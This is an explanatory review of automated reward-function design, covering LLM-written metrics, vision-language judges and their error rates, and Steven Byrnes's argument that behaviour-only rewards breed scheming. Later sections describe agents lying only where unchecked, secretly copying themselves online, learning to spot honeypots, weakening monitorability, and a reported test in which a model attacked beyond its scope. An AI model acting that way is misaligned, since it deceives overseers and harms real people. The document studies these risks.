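Task metrics and stored references both require someone to define in advance what counts as good. Often the designer has only a sentence describing the goal, such as a request for a racing agent that wins fairly. Language models are trained on a lot of text about driving, robots and games, so some researchers give a model that sentence and let it supply the criterion.

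An AI model can set the criterion by writing a metric, which is code that calculates a score from an agent's recorded data. People can read the code, and it always gives the same score for the same data, but the score leaves out any behaviour the code doesn't measure. Alternatively, the model can compare recordings of the trained agents and judge which one did better. It can then take into account behaviour nobody thought to measure, but its verdicts are harder to check.

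### Writing the metric

Cardenoso and Caarls took the first approach in LEARN-Opt, which needs only two pieces of text from its user. One states the objective, such as making a simulated ant run forward as fast as possible. The other describes the system being controlled, including what each action does, what each number in the agent's observations means, and when a run ends.

A language model writes eight reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each and records its behaviour in a table with named columns. The system then builds its own criterion:

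1. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes something to measure.
2. It writes code that calculates this measurement from the table, and the system tests the code on sample data.
3. It writes more code to rank the candidates, which means deciding whether high or low values are better.
4. The system repeats these steps until it has three separate "analysers". Each one votes for a candidate, and the majority wins.

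The model then writes variations on the winner, and the same three analysers judge each new batch. To choose the number of analysers, Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the system picked the same candidate as a hand-written metric across 150 sets of results. Agreement rose as they added analysers, up to three, but fell when each analyser used more than one measurement.

They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. Eureka had access to the hand-written metrics during its search, while LEARN-Opt did not. The table shows how agents trained with new random seeds performed on those metrics.

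| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best run | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Hovering (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Running ant (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Running humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
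| Opening a cabinet (share of steps with it open) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, although most of the differences are within the margin of error. The average run of either system did worse than the simulator's original reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need to run the search many times and keep the best result.

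That advice is hard to follow without a metric. The researchers used the hand-written metrics to identify the best of the ten runs, but LEARN-Opt is supposed to make those metrics unnecessary. A user with only the two texts would need another way to choose a run, and the experiments don't show how well the analysers would do it.

In a further experiment, LEARN-Opt used the hand-written metrics, with the rest of the system unchanged. The average run improved from 5.30 to 7.01 on the ant task and from 0.75 to 0.46 on the hovering task. It hardly changed on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, and got worse on the pole task. The best runs were about as good with either set of metrics. Generated metrics therefore seem to make the search less reliable on some tasks without making its best results worse.

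A metric is also easy to write for these tasks, because the objective of running as fast as possible can be measured as speed. Writing one is harder for an objective such as good sportsmanship, which has no obvious quantity to measure.

### Comparing the trained agents

In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues asked for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules of motorsport and shows sportsmanship towards other drivers. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions, and a filter keeps the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient. The system then trains an agent on each of the five. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares every pair of agents, so the system never writes a metric.

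A race is too long for the model to process at once, so it receives up to three minutes of each agent's driving in 15-second clips, together with game data such as positions and speeds. It describes the two agents' clips side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no ties allowed.

A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking. It fits a strength for each agent to the verdicts, just as a reward function is fitted to preferences, with strengths in place of returns. Because every pair meets exactly once, counting wins would give the same ranking. The top agent's reward function goes into the next round, along with one researcher's written comments on that agent's driving.

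Ma and colleagues compared the results with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time hitting other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Two variants of the system helped show which parts mattered. One wrote and trained a single reward function per round, with no filter or judge, and the other replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's.

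| | Full system | One candidate per round | No human comments | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs whose final agent stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Runs whose final agent placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Best agent's average distance behind the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m |

The single-candidate variant is a reasonable test of the judge's contribution, because picking one of five candidates at random would be much like writing only one. The judge appears to help, but three successes against one in ten runs could easily be luck. The human comments made a much larger difference. Without them, most runs ended with an agent that hit other cars or left the track too often. The full system replaced the metric but still relied on a person to watch the best agent in each round and explain what was wrong with it.

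The filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues found that it needed about 100 of the judge's earlier preferences to predict later ones clearly better than chance, but a full run collected only 40.

They also compared the model's judgements with those of ten people who knew the game. Two people agreed on which agent was better 78.5% of the time, and the model agreed with people 74.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's agreement was 71.5% when it had only the game's data and 63.0% when it had only video, which was all the people had. Its high agreement therefore depended mostly on data that a simulator can provide but a camera in the real world cannot.

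### Following the instruction and completing the task

A judge that sees behaviour can catch faults that a success metric misses. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid told to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Agents trained on Eureka's reward functions got the package there by kicking or throwing it. The success metric counted this as success because it measures only where the package ends up.

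The RDA system uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write reward functions with a component for each subtask. After training, the model scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason, based on images from three recorded runs per agent. In each round, RDA selects the reward function with the highest average score. In one round, the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso. The model identified the weak hand contact, and its next reward function rewarded forward progress only while both hands were touching the package.

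Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use videos to rate how well the final agents followed the instruction, which the researchers call alignment. They used the simulator's own test to check whether the agents completed the task.

| Tasks | RDA, alignment | Eureka, alignment | RDA, success | Eureka, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tabletop tasks | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average of 4 humanoid tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
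| Humanoid: delivering a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid: basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Tabletop: inserting a peg | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The visual judge was useful in the package task because both systems almost always delivered the package, and only the alignment rating distinguished pushing it from throwing it. In the basketball task, however, the judge wrongly gave RDA's agents a perfect rating for following the instruction. They never scored a basket, and the rating instructions reserved the top mark for videos in which the agent achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues explain that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from trying to throw it. Without basketball, RDA's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, compared with 0.46 for Eureka.

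There is better evidence that the visual feedback helps. On two tasks, the researchers added it to a version of Eureka that already reused its best trained agent from the previous round. Alignment rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and success, which the simulator measures without using an AI model, rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

### How closely generated metrics match human ratings

The basketball error was found only because the simulator had its own test. For many objectives, the only check is to ask people. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI systems that write text or code. It has a language model propose criteria for a task, adds suitable ones from a collection of 48 existing metrics, and uses about 80 human ratings to decide which to keep and how to weight them.

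They measured agreement with people using Kendall's τ, which equals the trajectory alignment coefficient when there are no ties. In that case, a τ of 0.38 means the metric orders 69% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.15 means about 57%.

| Task | Plain judge (Qwen3-32B) | AutoMetrics (Qwen3-32B) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Helpful chatbot replies | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
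| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Code completion | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Travel planning | 0.28 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

The generated metrics usually beat a plain judge, a language model given the same instructions as the human raters, but they still often disagreed with people. They were much better at detecting obvious damage. When the researchers deliberately made outputs worse, the metrics lowered the score in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. A metric like this is more useful for rejecting bad results than for choosing between two decent ones.

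Ryan and colleagues also used generated metrics to improve an airline customer-service agent. The agent solved 72% of 25 test tasks, compared with 68% after the same procedure with the true success measure and 60% with neither. The differences are small for so few tasks, and the metrics had already been fitted to the true success measure. LEARN-Opt has no such ratings to correct its metrics, and Ryan and colleagues warn that even with ratings, people should check for criteria that match the ratings only by coincidence.

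### Judge error on agents' behaviour

Both models in that study are small by current standards. Newer judges do better, at least at judging whether a robot completed a task. In *RoboJev* (October 2026), Chen trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts. On a familiar type of robot arm, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% from fewer images and without special training. On robots and laboratories absent from its robot training data, however, Chen's judge fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was built from, and its stated probabilities became much less reliable. The 78.2% figure is probably more relevant to a search for reward functions, because such a search keeps producing new behaviour.

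Judges make different kinds of mistakes. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of simulated robot video, tested its judge on 100 real clips. The judge passed only 10% of the failures but rejected about a third of the successes. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the judge made no errors about whether an agent had tapped or swiped, but it was wrong on 13% to 16% of questions about meaning, such as whether a summary was correct.

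Pairwise comparison can suffer from position bias. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that on four robot tasks, small models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which ranks robot policies with a visual judge and a Bradley-Terry model, shows the two videos in random order. This stops the bias from favouring any one policy, but the verdicts still contain less information than they seem to.

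The most detailed measurements come from software. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess 35 coding agents' attempts to fix 250 real software problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed fix but could not run the code. Li compared their verdicts with the results of automated tests.

| Judge | Failed fixes accepted (median agent) | Successful fixes rejected (median agent) |
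|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

The judges still put the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with a τ between 0.71 and 0.79. But the agents' true success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, so many comparisons were easy. Li also compared successive versions of the same agents, which were often close in quality. Eight of those 60 verdicts were for improvements that the tests could not confirm.

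On the same problems, the judges also accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. Stronger agents' failed fixes seem to be more convincing. If the same is true of agents trained on generated rewards, the judge will become less reliable as the search improves those agents.

Measuring a judge's error rates once and correcting for them does not solve this. Suppose the judge accepts a share T of successes and a share E of failures. If it accepts a share q of all an agent's attempts, the agent's true success rate is

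p = (q − E) / (T − E).

In an invented example, two agents each succeed half the time. The judge accepts 85% of the successes of both, but 40% of the old agent's failures and 60% of the new agent's. It therefore accepts 62.5% of the old agent's attempts and 72.5% of the new agent's, a false gain of 10 points. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on the old agent gives 50% and 72%, which increases the false gain to 22 points. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that error rates measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another.

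A judge that disagrees with a metric is not always wrong. In a customer-service benchmark, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score does not count. As with the thrown package, the judge may have detected something that the metric left out.

### Shared blind spots

A judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote the reward. If both models misunderstand the task in the same way, the mistake raises the reward's score. Suppose a designer asks for an agent that makes good use of the food in the earlier grid world. A language model might take this to mean staying close to food and write candidate C, which rewards that. A similar model might then write a metric for the average distance to food. C's agent, which stands beside the food and never eats, would get an excellent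 score.

Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If each of three analysers is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, like a single analyser. LEARN-Opt's three analysers come from the same model and the same description, and in the main experiments that model also wrote the rewards. Voting can therefore correct one analyser's unlucky choice of metric, but not a misunderstanding that all three share.

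Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the final agents to limit bias between the rater and GPT-5, which had designed the rewards. However, both models come from OpenAI, and GPT-5 also chose between reward functions during the search. A reward function could therefore be selected for producing behaviour that such models wrongly rate as correct. The basketball result is consistent with this, but it could also be an ordinary error by GPT-4.1.

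Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. In a set of web-browsing tasks that Li analysed, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Most other comparisons showed no clear difference.

Using a judge from another company removes favouritism but may leave other errors. On those web tasks, all 15 automatic evaluators, which included judges from several companies, were more lenient than average towards the strongest agent's failures and stricter towards the weakest agent's. Agreement between models can also hide an error they share. Other AI models labelled about a fifth of the training examples for Chen's judge. Of these, Chen kept only the ones on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed, and dropped any that Claude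 Opus 5.5 had labelled differently. This removes errors that only one model makes, but the new judge is still trained on errors that they all make.

Finding such errors requires a different kind of check, such as a simulator's success test, a program's test results or a sample of human ratings. Li recommends checking a sample of the current agents' outputs each time instead of relying on an old calibration. Once 80 tasks had reliable labels for both versions of a coding agent, adding the judge's verdicts reduced the uncertainty about the difference between the versions by only about 5%.

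## The case that theory must come before scoring

Scoring helps only if the search has produced at least one reward function worth choosing and the score can identify it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who wrote *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, doubts that either condition holds for the most capable future agents. Such agents could found and run a company, or learn to drive in a week as people do. He expects them to come from reinforcement learning combined with planning, roughly as in the human brain, whereas he thinks today's language models get most of their abilities from imitating text.

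In agents of this kind, a tiny change to the reward code can have huge effects. A program that gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing learns to win, but if the programmer swaps the two signs, it learns to lose. Yet Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He argues that the wrong reward function would give a powerful agent "callous indifference to whether people live or die". He thinks good reward functions are possible, because people's innate drives at least sometimes lead to compassion, but nobody knows how to write one.

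### A search space with no good options

The formula argmax F(L(r)) always returns a reward function, even if every candidate is bad. If an outer loop tries a thousand variations on candidate C from the food example, all of which reward the agent for standing beside food, it will pick the highest-scoring one even if none of the agents eats. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine a "100-dimensional snake pit", a reward function with 100 adjustable numbers in which every setting produces a dangerous agent. No method of choosing between the settings would make the agent safe.

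He expects any realistic search space that people could write today to be like this. More power, more money and less human interference would help a capable agent achieve almost any goal. Even with a friendly-sounding reward, such as one for each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button, an agent could get more reward by kidnapping the supervisor's children. Mixing several such goals in different proportions doesn't help if none includes concern for people.

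Byrnes does not prove that every candidate would be dangerous, but a mathematical result outside his argument shows how a whole space of reward functions can lack a right answer. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov reward functions, the standard kind, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Such a function expresses a task if the acceptable policies get a higher expected return than all other policies.

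In the simplest example, an agent on a grid must pick a direction and always move that way. The four acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. No Markov reward function ranks these four above every other policy.

A smaller, invented version shows why. An agent goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer doesn't mind which colour the agent presses, as long as it presses the same one in both rooms. Let a_R and a_B be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and b_R and b_B the rewards in the second.

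| Buttons pressed | Reward per round (without discounting) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | a_R + b_R | Yes |
| Blue, blue | a_B + b_B | Yes |
| Red, blue | a_R + b_B | No |
| Blue, red | a_B + b_R | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a_R + a_B + b_R + b_B, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones. Adding the last button pressed to the state fixes this, because the reward function can then reward a repeated colour. A search over the four numbers would never find that change, so someone has to understand the task well enough to make it.

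Abel and colleagues also describe an algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward function exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from one by a single action, visits every state. It then turns the task into linear inequalities and either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist. In their tests of random tasks in small environments, there were some tasks that no reward function could express under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know which of them the agent will be used in may be unable to choose a suitable one.

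These results show that gaps exist, but not that concern for people is one of them. The algorithm also needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable policies, which nobody has for an agent acting in the real world.

A score could be useful even when every candidate is bad, as long as it failed them all. Counting meals, for example, would show that all thousand variations on C are bad. Byrnes's case against scoring therefore also depends on the claim that the usual scores would not reveal a dangerous agent.

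### Lying and getting caught lying

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. This covers almost every reward function in use, including game scores and models trained on examples of good and bad answers. A penalty meant for lying can apply only when something detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

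Suppose an agent gains 2 points by lying, because the lie makes a task easier, and loses 10 points if the lie is detected. Suppose also that checks catch lies in 80% of situations, and that the agent can tell which ones.

| Policy | Average reward per situation | Lies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | None |
| Always lie | 2 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 | In 80% of situations |
| Lie only where there is no check | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | None |

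Training favours the third policy, the selective liar. An outer loop that scores agents by tasks completed and lies detected also favours it, because it has the same clean record as the honest agent and finds its tasks easier. Better checks reduce this advantage but eliminate it only if they catch every lie.

Task metrics, survival and judge models that evaluate recordings all have this fault because they assess only outward behaviour. Comparing a candidate with a trusted reward function doesn't help if the trusted function is itself behaviourist, because a candidate that matched it perfectly would have the same fault.

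Byrnes expects small evasions to grow into large ones. An agent might begin by leaving out a trivial detail and end by actively hiding what it has done. In his main example, an agent in a laboratory would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could get away with it. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost anything the agent was trained to do. He calls an agent a schemer if it pretends to cooperate while looking for such opportunities, even if none ever arises.

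Developers can set honeypots, which are fake opportunities for an agent to misbehave, and penalise the agent when it takes one. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on an agent but doesn't believe they would change what it wants. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and he will if a riot leaves the gate open and unguarded. He has learned which attempts fail, and an agent would learn to recognise honeypots in the same way.

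Others suggest that an agent would learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell". Byrnes replies that learning algorithms already handle exceptions that affect the reward. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue. He concedes that AI overseers that improve along with the agent might keep it from drifting all the way to extreme misbehaviour, but the agent still gains from any violations they miss.

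Any reward or score that relies on imperfect detection has this blind spot. It is less certain that agents will come to want what Byrnes predicts. He acknowledges that the argument isn't airtight, because training often fails to find strategies that would earn more reward. The argument also requires an agent that can tell when nobody is checking. In the example above, an agent that can't tell does best by never lying.

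### Rewards that respond to thoughts

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains why he thinks human compassion avoids this problem. He imagines a supernatural being offering him a button that would destroy a distant planet of billions of happy aliens. If he pressed it, his spouse would get a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An agent with a behaviourist reward would receive no penalty for that thought.

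His explanation begins with innate detectors in the brain for faces, voices and other signs of a person. The brain uses them to learn a broader model of what people are like. This model also responds to thoughts about absent people, but it updates only when a person is present. This preserves concern for absent people, because if the model kept updating in their absence, the brain would learn that harming someone far away has no unpleasant consequences.

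This account of the brain is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data. Not every reward that depends on an agent's inner state is helpful. Curiosity rewards, for example, depend on what is new to the agent, and he thinks they make agents harder to align with human intentions. He wants a theory that explains which inner signals produce lasting concern for others, in enough detail to program those signals.

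### Tuning drives in a simulation

One reader asked Byrnes whether simulation could help find such rewards. Programmers could build worlds with many learning agents, specify the constraints that a good reward function must satisfy, and let a computer search through combinations. The reader accepted that it would be naive to put agents in a cooperative world and expect that alone to solve the problem, but thought a search with the right requirements might work.

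Byrnes replied that theory must first provide a space in which at least some reward functions lead to good agents. He agreed that experiments may be necessary within that space. People differ in the strength of their innate drives, and those at either extreme often have serious psychological problems, but he wouldn't know how to calculate a healthy middle without data. He therefore called for careful thought about how to run the tests and tune the numbers.

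This leaves less disagreement than the title of his essay suggests. Theory would determine the form of the reward function, and a search would set its numbers. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations already divide the work this way. People wrote the formula and evolution set its weights, although the formula was not meant to represent compassion.

Byrnes still worries that the test world will differ from the real one. An agent raised among simulated companions might come to care about other AIs but not about people. If the simulation contains only AI agents, a reward function that makes them care about everyone would lead to the same behaviour, and get the same score, as one that makes them care only about AIs. A separate question is whether evolution in such a world would produce anything like human social drives.

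### Wrong goals from a correct reward

Experiments on much simpler agents show that this worry is reasonable. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained with a sound reward function remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

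A lack of practice did not cause the agent's failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, and that agent also ran past the coin. A modified agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, did pursue the coin.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach it. Training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered. Similarly, if every companion in a simulation is an AI, training does not show whether an agent should care about them as AIs or as beings that can suffer.

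The CoinRun result shows two problems with scoring reward functions by the performance of agents trained on them. On the training levels, the coin is always by the right-hand wall, so a function that rewards getting the coin and one that rewards reaching the wall would get the same score. On levels with the coin elsewhere, the sound reward function would get a low score because its agent had learned to go to the wall. Measures such as EPIC could distinguish the two functions without training an agent if the sampled transitions included coins in other places, but they couldn't predict what an agent would learn from either function.

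An agent can also create new conditions by succeeding. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, put an agent in a grid where it gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for touching a monster. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. The researchers trained it in runs of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are useful. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even when this meant collecting fewer apples. A score based on 25-step runs would have missed this. An agent trained in 100-step runs behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step runs.

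More varied training also worked in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This is encouraging for people who want to test and adjust reward functions by experiment, but Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position. For an agent that is supposed to be compassionate, nobody has a complete list of which differences between a simulation and the world might matter.

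### Language models in tests and in use

Language models can learn the wrong goal from a few examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. It behaved as though a question always had to come first, although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

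Claude Mythos 5, a much newer model, made a more serious mistake about whether it was in a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

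Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. This is less clear evidence of goal misgeneralisation than CoinRun, because a commercial language model learns from many kinds of data and reward. But it shows that a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to what it will do.

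An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better, which would make its score too high. But noticing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for such effects in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools, which partly reveal a model's internal representations. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a score for the effect.

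### Replies to Byrnes

One reply to Byrnes is that judging behaviour is often easier than producing it. Spam filters work well even though spammers try to defeat them, and a judge model can be as capable as the agent it assesses. Byrnes answers that it isn't easy to find out whether an agent would copy itself onto the internet if it has never had a real chance to. He adds that a judge able to match a highly capable agent's planning would itself have to be a highly capable agent that people could trust, and nobody knows how to build one. The reply to Byrnes is more convincing for tasks such as writing a mathematical proof, where any failure shows in the finished work. But judging finished work can be hard too, since Li's judges accepted many of the coding agents' failed fixes.

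Another reply concerns language models, which learn a great deal about human behaviour before anyone applies a reward. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggests that this earlier training supplies a range of possible behaviours from which reinforcement learning selects. If so, the search space may contain plenty of good options, because the reward only has to bring out considerate behaviour that is already in the model.

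Byrnes partly agrees, so his argument is mainly about other kinds of agent. He expects the benefit to shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and notes that models trained with automatically checked rewards have already lied and cheated. The selection could still favour the wrong behaviour, because a model that has read about both honest people and careful liars can imitate either, and a behaviourist reward may be the same for both.

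Interpretability is the most direct way to address the blind spot, because it would let evaluators score what happens inside an agent as well as what it does. Langosco and colleagues tried a simple version of this. Their CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin and some without. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. An evaluator could have used this result to detect the problem before seeing the agent run past a coin.

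However, the critic's estimates predicted the agent's behavior poorly. They were highest beside the end wall, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and that it would stop there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The actor had learned to move right regardless of the critic's estimates.

Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, but this too is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

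Byrnes's argument about detection can also apply to readings of an agent's internal states. If a reward function penalises deceptive thoughts but detects only some of them, training may favour the ones it misses. Byrnes accepts that at least some rewards based on an agent's thoughts would fail in this way. Developers could use the internal readings only for scoring, so that the agent never trains against them. But the outer loop might still favour reward functions whose agents happen to deceive the tool that takes the readings.

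## Whether a score can do without human judgement

Eureka tested up to 400 candidate reward functions on each of 29 tasks, and nobody had to watch the trained agents. People had still decided what every score would measure. In one task, two robot hands push two blocks towards separate targets. The agent gets 1 point if both blocks end up close enough, half a point if only the left one does, and nothing if only the right one does. The benchmark's designers had to choose this rule, and Ma and colleagues adopted it.

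### Four meanings of "without human judgement"

"Without human judgement" often means only that no person judges each candidate. That is enough to make a large search practical, and most of the methods described so far achieve it.

People can also give their verdicts once and let a program reuse them. Muslimani and colleagues can compare any number of candidate reward functions against the same stored preferences, although Ma and colleagues found in the Gran Turismo study that a small set of preferences predicts little.

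In other methods, no person judges any behaviour, but someone writes the metric or designs the environment that determines which agents survive. Sometimes an AI model judges instead. It learned its standards from human writing, so they also come from people, though probably not people who had this task in mind.

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, make no attempt to remove people. Their system asks them to compare trained agents throughout the search.

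| Method | What people contribute | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric (Eureka) | A success test | Once per task |
| Survival (Kanagawa and Doya, Bailey) | The rules of the world and the terms a reward function may contain | Once per world, plus adjustments if populations die out |
| Stored preferences (Muslimani and colleagues) | Comparisons between trajectories | Once per task, if they cover enough kinds of behaviour |
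| Demonstrations (PPAC) | Examples of expert behaviour | Once per task |
| Generated metric (LEARN-Opt) | A description of the goal and the system | Once per task |
| Judge model with comments (Gran Turismo) | A description of the goal, then comments on the best agent | Every round |
| Human comparison (Hazra and colleagues) | Preferences and comments on pairs of videos | Every generation |

All of these rows involve human choices. They differ in how many choices people make and whether people make them before or after seeing what the agents do. Someone who writes a metric has to foresee the ways an agent could go wrong, rather than just notice them in a video.

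### The chicken-and-egg objection

Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka's fitness function creates a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Anyone able to write a good measure of success could arguably have written a good reward function too, so automating the search only shifts the difficulty from writing the reward function to writing the fitness function. They connect this to Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can put into words. For example, most people can recognise good driving, but few could write a formula for it.

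Their system therefore uses human judgements as the fitness function. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per generation, and the system trains an agent on each. Evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour were good and which need work.

The Elo system, best known from chess, turns these choices into scores. Every reward function starts at 1,500. When A's agent meets B's, A's expected result is

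E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

where σ_A and σ_B are the current scores. A's score then changes by 32 × (result − E_A), with a result of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two reward functions at 1,500, the winner gains 16 points. One at 1,600 that loses to one at 1,500 drops by about 20, because it was expected to win. GPT-4 then changes one component of a high-scoring reward function, or combines parts of two, with the evaluators' comments as guidance.

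Hazra and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that has to open a door. They ran two versions of both their system and Eureka, one with human feedback and one with a hand-written metric and automatic feedback. New evaluators then compared the best agents from each version.

| Source of the agent | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
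| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a written metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a written metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward function | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback helped both systems on every task. It raised REvolve's rating by 46 to 72 points, which by the Elo formula means winning about 57% to 60% of direct comparisons. The agents selected by human preference also scored higher on the written metrics, which had played no part in selecting them. Their advantage was therefore not limited to human comparisons, where they might be expected to do well.

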